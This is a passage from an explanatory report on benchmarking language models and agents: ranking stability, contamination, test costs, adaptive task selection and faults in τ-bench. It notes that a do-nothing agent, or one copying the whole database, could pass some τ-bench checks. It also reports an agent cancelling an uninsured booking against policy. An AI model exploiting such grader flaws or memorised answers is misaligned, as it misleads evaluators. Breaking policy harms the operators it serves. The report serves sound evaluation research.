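| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 25.0 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 8.0 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 8.7 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 7.0 | 35.7 |

Five systems form ten pairs, and a pair is inverted if two tests put it in opposite orders. Between the first question and the third, only Haiku and GPT-4o are inverted. Rank correlation sums up such comparisons in one number, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. One version, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number of inverted pairs, divided by the number of all pairs, as *Don't Pass@k* (2025) sets out for rankings without ties. Here it is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Spearman's version uses the difference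 d between each system's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)).

Haiku and GPT-4o each move one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

A system loses its lead only if its score drops by at least that many points more than its rival's. Haiku was 14.1 points ahead of GPT-4o on the first question, but by the third it had lost 17.0 points more than GPT-4o and was 2.9 behind. The loss of the lead is too large to be chance, but the 95% intervals of the two later scores overlap, so it is unclear which model is better by the third question. GPT-5 stayed ahead of GPT-4o, but its lead shrank from 17.0 to 8.8 points, which matters to a customer deciding whether the better model is worth a higher price.

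The conversation may not have caused these changes, because the third question differs from the first. Three of the five models did even worse with the physician's replies in the history, and Munnangi and Savage conclude that follow-up questions are harder. Another possible reason is that the physicians' replies were shorter, averaging 62 words compared with 227 to 386 for the models' replies. A model that imitated the short replies would lose points for leaving out safety advice. Replacing the history reversed the order of three of the ten pairs of models, although two of those reversals depend on differences of less than a point.

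The choice of measure had a larger effect than either change. Munnangi and Savage also scored consistency, which is 100 minus the average difference between the scores of a model's best and worst replies in a conversation. Llama ranked first on consistency because it was seldom fully right, which left less room for its score to drop. Eight of the ten pairs of models rank in the opposite order from their scores on the first question.

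### The same request alone and in conversation

*TurnWise* ends each conversation with a request from AlpacaEval, a fixed set of single requests, so models are scored on the same requests with and without a preceding conversation. Eight of the ten models scored lower in conversation, but only two of the 45 pairs of models changed order. GPT-5.2 went from 0.1 points ahead of GPT-4.1 to 0.4 behind, and Qwen 3 32B went from 1.6 ahead of GPT-5 Nano to 0.5 behind. The rank correlation between the two settings is 0.98.

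The order held because the models' scores on single requests varied widely, from 16.3 to 88.5, while the changes in conversation ranged only from a loss of 7.7 points to a gain of 2.4. *TurnWise* concludes that tests with single requests miss a distinct ability. Some models do lose more than others, but a customer would have chosen the same one from either test. The conversation test is also mild, since the last message contains everything the model needs and another model wrote the earlier replies.

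In a harder comparison, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* tested ten language models with seven retrieval methods, which find documents for a model to read. The models answered 750 questions that require several facts, both in full and in conversations where a simulated user revealed them clue by clue, as in Lost in Conversation. Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma 4 31B on the complete questions, but the two were about level in conversation because Gemma lost only 0.7 points. GPT-5.6 Luna was the best model in both settings.

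The retrieval methods show a similar pattern. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answer, averaged over all ten models and five sets of questions. In the conversations, the search used everything the user had said so far.

| Retrieval method | Complete question | All clues in one message | Clues over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 43.5 | 43.8 |
| RAPTOR | 46.4 | 38.3 | 40.5 |
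| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 44.2 | 40.8 |
| Dense | 45.4 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| ToG-2 | 44.4 | 41.6 | 40.7 |
| BM25 | 36.5 | 24.8 | 30.0 |
| LightRAG | 36.3 | 34.3 | 34.2 |

HippoRAG2 lost the most points in conversation but still came first. Four of the 21 pairs of methods switched order, and all four had been within about two points of each other on the complete questions. The largest reversal was between BM25 and LightRAG, which scored almost the same on the complete questions but were 4.2 points apart in conversation.

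All four reversals in ranking appear in the middle column, where the user sends every clue in a single message. BM25 searches for the words in the query, so it does worse when the clues are worded differently from the original question, and it recovered somewhat when the clues arrived one at a time. A fixed test with reworded questions would have shown these reversals without any conversation.

The largest change of order was in the LTM Benchmark, when tasks were interleaved instead of given separately. Llama 3 70B fell from second of the nine plain models to eighth, while Claude 3 Opus came first both times. If we exclude GPT-4o-mini, whose score on the separate tasks is uncertain, 8 of the 28 pairs of models changed order, and five of those pairs included Llama. Something other than interleaving may explain Llama's drop, so this is weak evidence that mixing tasks reorders systems.

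### How contamination distorts a ranking

Contamination can also change the ranking, because a model that has memorized the answers scores higher than its ability warrants. As with losses in conversation, the ranking changes only if the effect is larger for some systems than for others.

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) explains that the methods for detecting contamination depend on what testers can see. If they have the training data, they can search it for runs of words that also occur in the test, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 with runs of 13 words. This search misses paraphrased or translated questions. If testers can see only the probability the model gives each word, they can check whether the test's exact wording is suspiciously predictable. That works poorly for large models, partly because they go through their enormous training data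 only a few times.

Testers who can see only a model's replies can check for contamination by hiding part of a question and asking the model to fill it in. *LLMEval-Fair* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 supplied hidden answer options from MMLU word for word more than half the time. But a model can sometimes guess the missing words, so a match doesn't prove contamination.

Renewed tests reduce the risk by using questions written after the model's training data was collected, and private tests reduce it by keeping the questions out of public view. Neither method eliminates the risk. Tan, Li and Shen (2026) point out in *Uncheatable Eval* that the end date of a model's training data may be uncertain and that a new text may contain copies of older ones. New questions also stop being new for models trained on later data, and private questions can become public.

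### A private test with a different order

*LLMEval-Fair* uses a private bank of over 220,000 questions from Chinese university examinations, drawing 1,000 at random for each run. It compares the resulting model ranking with those from two public tests, C-Eval and AGIEval. The rank correlations were 0.66 for C-Eval, 0.66 for the Chinese part of AGIEval and 0.71 for the English part. C-Eval ranked 26.7% of model pairs in the opposite order, and AGIEval 13.3%. *LLMEval-Fair* attributes these differences to contamination.

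The study covered nearly 60 models, but this comparison used only six. Six models form 15 pairs, so the percentages represent four and two inverted pairs. None of the correlations differs significantly from zero, but with so few models they are also compatible with close agreement. Correlations calculated from the published ranks, 0.60 for C-Eval and 0.89 for AGIEval, differ slightly from the published correlations.

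Two pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on AGIEval, but their scores on the private test were close, with gaps of 0.7 and 1.1 points. Four pairs switched order on C-Eval, and three of them were less than 1.5 points apart on the private test. In the fourth pair, Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 on C-Eval but 5.1 points lower on the private test.

The researchers also ran their fill-in test for memorised questions, using 1,000 questions from each source and three attempts per question. The table compares the successes with the change in rank.

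| Model | C-Eval questions completed | Private questions completed | Difference | Place on C-Eval compared with the private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 136 | 80 | 56 | Two lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 224 | 179 | 45 | Two higher |
| Doubao 1.5 | 117 | 76 | 41 | Two higher |
| Qwen3-32B | 72 | 36 | 36 | One lower |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 48 | 14 | Same |

DeepSeek completed more C-Eval questions than Doubao, even though C-Eval ranked DeepSeek two places lower than the private test did. This contradicts *LLMEval-Fair*, which states that the two models C-Eval favoured most, Claude and Doubao, completed the most questions. Models also completed many private questions, so part of each count must reflect good guessing or exam questions that were already circulating. Subtracting the private count from the C-Eval count further weakens the link between completing questions and being favoured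 by C-Eval, because DeepSeek then has the largest excess.

Differences in content could equally explain the inversions. The private test covers a different mix of subjects and converts multiple-choice questions into other formats, and GPT-4o grades the explanation as well as the answer. In a check on five models, changing the format raised o3-mini's score by 5.9 points and lowered the other four models' scores, though their order stayed the same. To isolate contamination, a tester would need to compare old and new questions on the same subjects, in the same format and with the same grading. The question bank can no longer serve as a private test, because its makers have published all of it.

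### Higher scores in the same order

Xiao and Cheng (2026) made a comparison much closer to this in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They used results from 47 public models on four well-known tests, with both the original questions and paraphrases that require the same skill. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. Paraphrasing can also make a question harder for every model, so they subtracted the difference between original and paraphrased scores for a model that had not seen the test. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, this adjustment was about 21 points.

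They first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. It measured an average advantage of 18.7 points for these models, and almost none for models trained only on legitimate practice questions. On GSM8K, two of the models trained on test questions fell 10 and 17 places when paraphrases replaced the original questions. The method can therefore detect a distorted ranking.

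Among the public models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written questions in place of the paraphrases, the correlation was 0.972. Only 3 of 188 model-test pairs showed signs, on both comparisons, that the model had gained more from contamination than the others. In a simulation, half of the models needed an unfair advantage of about 16 points before the ranking changed noticeably.

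These models are from the older generation of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and later training methods may make contamination harder to detect. The paraphrase comparison also failed to detect contamination in models trained on the paraphrases themselves, though the newly written questions did detect it. Even so, testing 47 models on matched questions gives much better evidence than testing six on different examinations.

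Tan and colleagues measured how well 80 newer models predicted text published shortly before the test, and compared this with the models' accuracy on MMLU, which is years old. Models that predicted the text better tended to score higher on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Size probably accounts for much of the agreement, since the models ranged from about half a billion to 36 billion parameters. They were also base models, which have had no training in conversation.

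Two tests' scores can correlate at 0.88 and still rank many pairs of systems in opposite orders. If the scores were normally distributed, about 15% of pairs would be inverted, slightly more than the 13.3% that *LLMEval-Fair* presents as a distortion.

### How far scores move together

Fixed tests of different subjects tend to rank models similarly. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examined 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. A single underlying score for each model accounted for 90% of the variation in results. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found one general factor, and smaller links between tests of similar content, such as mathematics.

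This agreement makes it likely that a model with a large lead on one test will do well on another. It is less useful for comparing models of similar strength, since the remaining 10% may determine their order. All five tests are also fixed, so the result can't show that they predict performance in conversation.

Models can rank differently even across tests of conversation. Ye and colleagues ranked their 22 model configurations separately on six abilities that depend on earlier turns. All the rankings were positively correlated, but the ranking for tracking changing requirements correlated at only 0.47 to 0.64 with four of the others. A model that is good at recalling an early detail may still be poor at tracking the user's changes to it.

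*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compared a ranking of models from conversations in European languages with rankings from other tests. Agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.60 with LMArena, where people vote on models' answers, 0.40 with a test of difficult science questions, 0.20 with a broad expert-level examination and 0.00 with a test of web research. These figures cover only five models, so a tau of 0.60 means that two of the ten pairs of models were ranked in opposite order, and two unrelated rankings would agree at least that well about 12% of the time. The tests also differ in language and subject, so the conversational format may not explain why the rankings differ.

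A fixed test seems to predict how people rank systems in conversation much better when it covers what they talk about. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), the average score on fixed Basque tests had a rank correlation above 0.80 with people's votes on Basque conversations. The correlation was weaker and not significant for English tests, and Spanish tests showed no correlation on average.

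*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports high correlations between fixed tests and human ratings of chat models in most areas. The correlations were mostly negative for safety and near zero for help with language and open questions. Each correlation rests on only four scores, and two unrelated rankings of four items match exactly one time in 24. The results are encouraging for fixed tests, but the study could not have detected modest changes in ranking.

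### When a fixed test is enough for ranking

A fixed test is enough to tell which system will lead in conversation when the leader's margin is larger than any plausible difference in how many points the systems lose there. The retrieval methods lost between 2.1 and 6.8 points, so no lead above 4.7 points could have disappeared. The corresponding limit is about 10 points in *TurnWise* and 18 in the medical conversations. These limits apply only to the systems and tasks in each study, but they show why a lead of 30 points is usually safer than a lead of 3, which conversation could plausibly erase.

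A high correlation between two tests across many systems is little help for comparing close competitors, because most pairs of systems are easy to order. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) therefore proposes calculating Kendall's tau only for pairs whose scores differ by less than a chosen amount. A buyer could set that amount to the score gap between the systems they are comparing and see how often the cheaper test orders such pairs correctly.

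Fixed tests also fail to rank systems with nearly perfect scores. In Tack and colleagues' arithmetic tests, nine models were within 3.5 points of one another on complete questions, but the range grew to 9.5 points when the user changed the request.

Conversational testing is also worthwhile when the systems differ in how they handle earlier messages, such as through context window size, memory system or retrieval method, or when the work requires an ability that the fixed test leaves out, such as asking for missing details. If one developer may have trained on the test questions, new questions in the same format are a better remedy than a conversational test.

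For most choices, it makes sense to run a fixed test on all the candidates and a conversational test only on those that score near the top. The fixed test should resemble the intended work, and the cut-off should be generous. In the medical conversations, a cut-off of 10 points below the leader would have kept GPT-5 and Haiku but excluded GPT-4o, even though it caught up with Haiku by the third question.

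## What it costs to build and run interactive tests

Conversational tests cost more than separate questions mainly because the model processes the earlier messages again at every turn. This expense grows with the length of the conversation, so a long scripted test can cost as much as an interactive one. An interactive test adds the cost of the simulated user, and both kinds of test need people to write and check the tasks.

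### Why long conversations are expensive

Suppose each turn adds m tokens, counting the user's message and the reply. At turn k the model handles km tokens, so the total over n turns is

m + 2m + … + nm = m·n(n + 1)/2.

If a model processes the whole conversation again at every turn, 100 turns of 200 tokens each add up to 1.01 million tokens. The same messages and replies total 20,000 tokens as 100 separate prompts. Splitting the 100 turns evenly among ten conversations reduces the total to 110,000 tokens, while doubling the length of a single conversation roughly quadruples its total.

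Caching makes this repetition cheaper. The provider stores the model's computation for text it has already processed, and charges less when the next request begins with exactly the same text. *TraceBench* (2026), a test of agents that look for causes in time-series data, lists cached input at a tenth of the price of fresh input for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. For Opus, a million tokens cost $5 as fresh input, $0.50 as cached input and $25 as output. The table applies these prices to 100 turns, each with a 50-token message and a 150-token reply, and ignores any charge for storing the text.

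| | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate prompts | $0.025 | $0.375 | $0.40 |
| One conversation with caching | $0.587 | $0.375 | $0.96 |
| One conversation without caching | $4.975 | $0.375 | $5.35 |

Caching lowers the price of rereading, but the amount of rereading still grows with the square of the conversation's length. A 1,000-turn conversation would cost about $55 with caching, 57 times as much as a 100-turn one.

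A memory system can avoid most of the rereading. In the longest SCALE-QA threads, Feng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read about 1.05 million tokens for each question, and each answer took 24 seconds. When the model instead read about 1,300 tokens selected by their memory system, an answer took two seconds and accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.5%.

### What published tests cost

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues spent about $7,200 and 142 hours running the LTM Benchmark on 15 agents in six settings. They ran eight of the 90 combinations twice, for a total of about 98 runs, which averaged $73 and almost an hour and a half each. Laban and colleagues estimate that the more than 200,000 conversations in Lost in Conversation cost about $5,000. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report spending about $40,000 to test nine models on nine agent benchmarks.

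| Test | Total cost | What it paid for | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTM Benchmark | $7,200 | About 98 runs, most with 33 tests | $73 per run, or about $2.26 per test |
| Lost in Conversation | $5,000 | Over 200,000 short conversations | Under 2.5 cents per conversation |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | $40,000 | 21,730 attempts at single tasks | $1.84 per attempt |

One test in the LTM Benchmark therefore cost about 90 times as much as one conversation in Lost in Conversation. Length probably explains most of the difference. By the formula above, a model processes 3,000 tokens over five turns of 200 tokens each, and 36 million over 600 such turns, which would fill a memory span of 120,000 tokens. The actual LTM runs used fewer tokens because the software wrote many of the replies to filler itself, and no model can read beyond its context window. The two projects also used different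 models at different prices, and two of the three main conditions in Lost in Conversation have only one exchange.

Of the nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, only the airline tasks from τ-bench have a simulated customer, and they are among the cheapest to run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median cost of $22 for the 50 airline tasks, or 44 cents each, compared with $163 for 50 programming tasks. The choice of agent affects cost more than the choice of benchmark, since an airline task cost anywhere from 1 cent to $3.61. For a test of web browsing, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 with one agent and $1,577 with another whose accuracy differed by only two percentage points. They did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on that test because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

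Interactive tests remain expensive to run in 2026. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running a recent model once through a set of programming tasks can cost from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) estimates that ten attempts at each of 278 customer service tasks from τ-bench produce 11.3 million tokens of agent output. At $25 per million tokens, that output costs $283, before any charge for input.

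Dollar figures go out of date quickly. For example, the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) also warns that inconsistent cost accounting can distort comparisons between agents. If testers publish the numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens, readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

Long conversations also take time. Kapoor and colleagues reduced weeks of testing to hours by running tasks on hundreds of virtual machines at once. Messages within a conversation can't be run in parallel because each can be sent only after the previous reply, so the 33 interleaved tests of an LTM run must take place in one long sequence.

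Interleaving reduces the amount of text needed, because each test serves as filler for the others. At a span of 120,000 tokens, running every test alone with filler would take 33 conversations of about that length. The LTM Benchmark lacks this control, which would be expensive at long spans. At 2,000 tokens, the span at which the researchers measured the effect of interleaving, thirty conversations of ten 200-token turns would cost less than $3 per agent at the Opus prices above, even without caching.

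### Writing and checking the tasks

Reusing an existing benchmark saves a lot of human work. Laban and colleagues prepared 90 to 120 split instructions for each of their six tasks. Checking and editing each set by hand took one to four hours, or less than three minutes per instruction, partly because the original benchmarks already had answers and scoring programs. They also read several hundred finished conversations to look for mistakes by the simulated user or the software that interpreted the agent's replies. They found mistakes in fewer than 5% of them, and mistakes that hurt the agent in fewer than 2%.

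Feng and colleagues had to create new questions for SCALE-QA. People wrote 50 to 100 examples, and a language model expanded them into candidate conversations and questions. Automatic filters accepted 28.8% of the candidates, checking for example that a model could answer the question with the relevant messages and usually could not without them. Three people then reviewed candidates for ambiguity and other faults, and accepted 84.3%. If these rates apply in sequence, the 3,000 final questions required

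3,000/(0.288 × 0.843) ≈ 12,400 candidates.

The reviewers would have seen about 3,560 of these. At two minutes each, one person would need about 119 hours to read them all.

Three other people checked 300 of the finished questions without seeing the answer key. Individually, they agreed with the key on 91%, 96.3% and 99% of the questions. At least two of them agreed on an answer for 299 questions, and that answer matched the key on 296. A single checker might therefore have rejected many good questions, which is a reason to pay for more than one. All six reviewers and checkers were unpaid members of the research group, so we can't tell from this project what the work would cost at normal wages.

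New tasks for τ-bench take more work to write because the customer's story, the database, the agent's tools and policy, and the expected final state all have to fit together. Nakash and colleagues say this is why testers usually repeat existing tasks instead of writing new ones.

Kapoor and colleagues estimate that, before they built shared software for the purpose, setting up someone else's benchmark could take a person a full week. They also paid to run an agent from τ-bench's official code, then had to discard the results after discovering that the agent's instructions contained examples from the test.

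Human participants are a recurring expense because every new agent needs new conversations. Suppose a conversation takes 15 minutes and participants earn $15 an hour. Fifty airline conversations would then cost about $190 in pay, compared with a median of $22 for a complete simulated run. Covering all 165 original τ-bench tasks three times, as Zhou and colleagues did with 451 people, would cost about $1,860 for one agent. The pay figures are illustrative, and recruitment and checking would add to the total.

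### More tasks or more repetitions

A tester with money for 400 conversations could run 400 tasks once each or 40 tasks ten times each. The better choice depends on what the tester wants to measure.

Let B be the variance in success rates between tasks, and W the average variance between repeated attempts at the same task. With t tasks and r attempts at each, the standard error of the average score is

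√((B + W/r)/t).

Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time on average, and its success rates on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Then B is 0.09 and W is 0.12.

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points |
| 40 | 10 | 5.0 points |

If new tasks are free, running more tasks gives a better estimate of an average score than repeating the same ones. If writing a task costs w and running a conversation costs c, the best number of attempts per task is √((w/c) × (W/B)). With w at $10 and c at 44 cents, this is between five and six. If 20 agents are tested on the same tasks, they share the writing cost, so w falls to 50 cents per agent and one attempt at each task is close to optimal. A public benchmark that hundreds of developers use should therefore have many tasks, while a company testing a single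 agent may do better with fewer tasks, each repeated several times.

A tester has to repeat runs to measure how reliable an agent is. Lost in Conversation ran each instruction ten times, which made this possible but multiplied its cost by ten. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues chose instead to test many agents and memory spans. They spent the rest of their budget on second runs where they thought these would help most, such as for high-scoring agents with similar scores.

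The same 98 runs could have covered all 15 agents three times in each of the isolated and 2,000-token settings. This would have shown the effect of interleaving much more clearly and probably cost far less, since both settings are short. But it would have given no information about long conversations, which were a main reason for building the benchmark.

### Choosing the most informative tasks

A task that all agents pass, or all fail, doesn't help rank them. Ndzomga therefore tested a rule that keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. Across seven benchmarks, it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. For τ-bench's airline tasks, it kept 28 of 50, saving a median of about $10 per agent. The rankings on the short and full versions had a correlation of about 0.95.

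The shorter test preserves rankings much better than scores. In the hardest of Ndzomga's comparisons, the best selection methods explained on average only 54% of the variation in agents' scores on the full test. The rule therefore suits a buyer choosing between agents, but not a researcher who needs scores to measure a performance gap. It also requires complete results from at least five to ten earlier agents, and a sudden improvement in new agents can make the chosen tasks too easy.

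Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, goes further and chooses different questions for each system. Its basic formula gives the probability of a correct answer as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. The information a question provides about ability is

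I = a²p(1 − p).

Suppose θ is 0 and two questions each have a discrimination of 2. The first has a difficulty of 0, so its p is 0.5 and its information is 1. The second has a difficulty of 2, so its p is 0.018 and its information is 0.07. The first question, whose difficulty matches θ, gives about 14 times as much information because the system will almost certainly fail the second.

An adaptive test uses this formula to pick each new question, as *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes. The test can stop after a fixed number of questions or when the estimate of ability is precise enough.

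*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* used this adaptive method to follow six models during training, with question difficulties estimated from the results of 102 other models. On MMLU, the method used one-fiftieth as many questions as random selection and gave steadier and more predictive results. The benefit was largest for very short tests. With 10 questions, its predictions of a model's rank on a related benchmark were off by an average of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for random selection. With 500 questions, the average errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places. The method also avoided faulty questions, which tend to have low discrimination. On average, a random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 with a wrong answer key, and an adaptive set of the same size contained 0.01.

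The method becomes less useful when a new model is better than all the earlier ones. Questions that no earlier model answered correctly all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the software can't rank them by how informative they would be. The difficulty estimates therefore need regular updates with results from new models.

Conversational tests pose further problems. Researchers have tried few agents on most of them, and Ndzomga had complete results from only 26 agents for the airline tasks. In those results, success on one task only weakly predicted success on another, with an average correlation of 0.08, which fits poorly with the idea of a single ability. The formula also assumes that answers are independent once ability is known, which is doubtful for tasks that share a conversation. Adaptive selection is therefore better suited to choosing the next separate conversation than the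 next task within one.

*EarlyEval* instead saves money within a run by predicting whether an agent will succeed and stopping early. On three benchmarks for tool-using agents, this substantially reduced steps while largely preserving success rates and rankings. In a customer-service conversation, though, early stopping would miss an unexpected failure near the end, such as the agent breaking policy after the customer objects.

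### Branching from a saved conversation

Repeated conversations often begin in almost the same way, with a greeting, a login and a question about the booking. Slight differences in wording prevent caching from helping much. Nakash and colleagues found that separate attempts at the same τ-bench task had only about 0.5% of their tokens in an identical opening. Their method, DIVERT, saves conversations partway through and restarts them with a different user message:

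1. The software runs some complete conversations and saves the state before each user message, including the agent's history and the database.
2. A language model reads a finished conversation and picks the user message whose replacement would change the agent's behaviour most.
3. The model writes three alternatives that should keep the user's original goal.
4. The software selects the one least similar in meaning to the original message, restores the saved state and continues from there.

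In one airline conversation, the customer wanted to cancel a booking but could not prove it was insured, and the agent correctly refused. In the new branch, the customer gave an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancelled the booking even though the airline's records showed no insurance. The customer might never have given that number if the whole conversation had been restarted.

A branched conversation required 19.6% fewer agent tokens on average than a full one. The net saving was about 930 tokens, or 16% of an ordinary conversation, after adding the simulated user's savings and subtracting the tokens used to choose and write new messages. Branches shared 35% to 58% of their tokens exactly, so caching could save more, although the researchers did not measure this.

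They also compared six full conversations per airline task with two full conversations and four branches, using the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B as the agent. Branching raised the number of tasks with at least one failure from 40 to 43 out of 50, and failures per 100,000 agent tokens from 15.2 to 18.2. Across three kinds of customer service, with twelve conversations per task, the average number of tasks with a failure rose only from 78 to 81. Branching finds more failures per token, but repeating full conversations also finds most of the failing tasks.

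The simulated user may have caused some of the failures. A language model judged that 25% of the new airline messages did not serve the task's purpose, compared with 28% of the original ones. Both figures are high, but the model was given each message without the rest of the conversation, so it may have rejected harmless replies such as a booking number.

The main drawback is that the failure rate no longer estimates how often the agent would fail in ordinary use, because DIVERT deliberately looks for messages that will change the agent's behaviour, and several branches can share the same early mistake. To get both kinds of result, a tester can calculate the success rate from the complete conversations alone and use the branches only to look for failures.

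## Whether scores stay comparable when the test changes

A benchmark may need to change because its tasks contain mistakes, its questions leak into training data, or the best agents start to pass everything. But after a change, a higher score may reflect a better agent or just an easier test.

Researchers give conflicting advice about whether to change a test's environment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends varying it, for example by renaming database fields, and rerunning agents at regular intervals, because agents in real use have to cope with such changes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend freezing the environment when the test is released. One of their examples is OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer, which relied on live websites. Site redesigns broke 13 of its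 46 web-browser tasks, and a leading agent's score on that part was 28 points too low.

The two recommendations are compatible if a benchmark's makers control and record every change. OSWorld's tasks changed without anyone deciding to change them, and readers of the scores could not have known.

### Faults in τ-bench

τ-bench, the customer-service test with a simulated customer, has gone through several rounds of correction. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing at all passes 38% of its airline tasks. In these tasks the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent using GPT-4o, which did try to help, passed only 35% of the airline tasks. In a few other tasks, the check looks for a piece of database text anywhere in the agent's messages, and an agent could pass by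 copying out the entire database.

These faults make the test too easy, but others make it too hard. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read records of 13 models on the 50 airline tasks and found errors in 25 of them. In nine, the answer key contradicts the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight when the policy forbids it. Eight give the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. The other eight have faults in the database, the tools or the grading, such as an upgrade tool that changes the price but not the cabin.

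Removing these 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 (the chance that an agent succeeds in all five attempts) from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply a pass^5 of 1.6% on the removed tasks. The gap between the removed and remaining tasks is partly a result of the method, since Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed.

Their automated check also covered only failed runs, so it could not find tasks that a silent agent passes. In 13 of the 25 tasks they kept, the customer pushes the agent to break the policy, and a correct refusal may well leave the database unchanged. The cleaned test may therefore still have the fault that Zhu and colleagues described.

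Careful auditors also disagree about which tasks are faulty, so the corrected version of a test depends on who corrected it. In *SABER*, an earlier study of agents' failures on τ-bench, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) flagged 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Kirgis and colleagues compared that list with their own and found that the two groups agreed on 41 tasks, rejecting 20 and keeping 21. When Kirgis's group had language models do the same audit, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33.

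### Several tests under one name

Sierra makes the test, and its *τ-Bench* project page describes more than 75 task fixes in the latest edition. The fixes remove wrong expected actions, clarify instructions and change requirements that no agent could meet. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement credits many of them to Amazon's audit and several to Anthropic, whose own models are evaluated on the test. Barres, one of the test's makers, gives the release dates of the second and third editions.

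| Edition | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | June 2024 | First release, with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks |
| τ²-bench | June 2025 | Code fixes and new telecom tasks |
| τ²-bench Verified | Late 2025 | Amazon's corrections to the tasks |
| τ³-bench | March 2026 | More than 75 task fixes, new banking tasks and a voice version |

Researchers do not all switch to a new edition at once. In May 2026, Kirgis and colleagues started from the original airline tasks, while *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) used the Verified ones. A reader comparing airline scores from the two papers could easily assume they came from the same test.

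*AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a version of the airline test and keeps τ²-bench's scoring rule character for character, so that its scores can be compared with published ones. For that comparison to hold, the tasks and the simulated customer also have to match.

The corrections have not stopped an agent that does nothing from passing some tasks. *Veritas* (2026), a November audit, found 24 airline tasks in which the reference solution never changes the database, so the check cannot distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent does nothing. The audit also covers banking tasks, which arrived with τ³-bench, so it probably used the corrected airline tasks too. Zhu and colleagues' figure of 38% corresponds to 19 tasks, so the number of such tasks may have risen. One possible reason is that when an answer key that wrongly demanded a cancellation is corrected, the right outcome becomes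 a refusal, which an agent can pass by doing nothing.

Corrections can also make older human data harder to reuse. Zhou and colleagues had collected three sessions with real people for each of the 165 original tasks, 495 in all. When Kantharuban and Mueller reused these sessions in October 2026, they were left with 483 because τ²-bench no longer contained several of the tasks.

Losing 2.4% of the sessions does little harm, but the agent's reported success rate also fell, from 63.6% of conversations in Zhou and colleagues to 61% in Kantharuban and Mueller. Even if all 12 lost sessions had been successes, removing them would only have lowered the rate to 62.7%. The rest of the difference must have another cause, perhaps corrected answer keys or a different way of averaging.

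### When the models inside a test change

An interactive test can change even if nobody edits its tasks, because it relies on other models. In the original instructions for Sierra's *τ-bench*, GPT-4o simulates the customer. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) used GPT-4.1 instead, and *Divergent Paths* (2026) used the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Scores from these studies would not be comparable even with identical tasks, since changing the simulated customer can change an agent's score.

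The LTM Benchmark changed in the same way. In March 2024, GoodAI used GPT-3.5 to interpret the agent's replies in the restaurant test, and GPT-3.5 sometimes divided them so oddly that the order made no sense. The conference version later that year used GPT-4 turbo instead, which made errors of its own. An agent's restaurant score could therefore differ between the two versions even if the agent behaved identically.

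GoodAI also stopped using a GPT model to grade the directions test, because the model had sometimes accepted wrong answers. The replacement program follows the agent's directions step by step and checks whether they end in the right place. This is a better way to grade the test, but an agent whose wrong directions used to pass would now get a lower score.

A company can also withdraw a model. Google shut down Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2025, and Anthropic ended general access to Claude 3 Opus through its API in January 2026. These were two of the strongest plain models in the LTM Benchmark, and most researchers can no longer rerun them. OpenAI scheduled two preview versions of GPT-4 turbo for shutdown in March 2026. Llama 3 70B and the two Mixtral models have public weights, so anyone with enough computing power can still run them.

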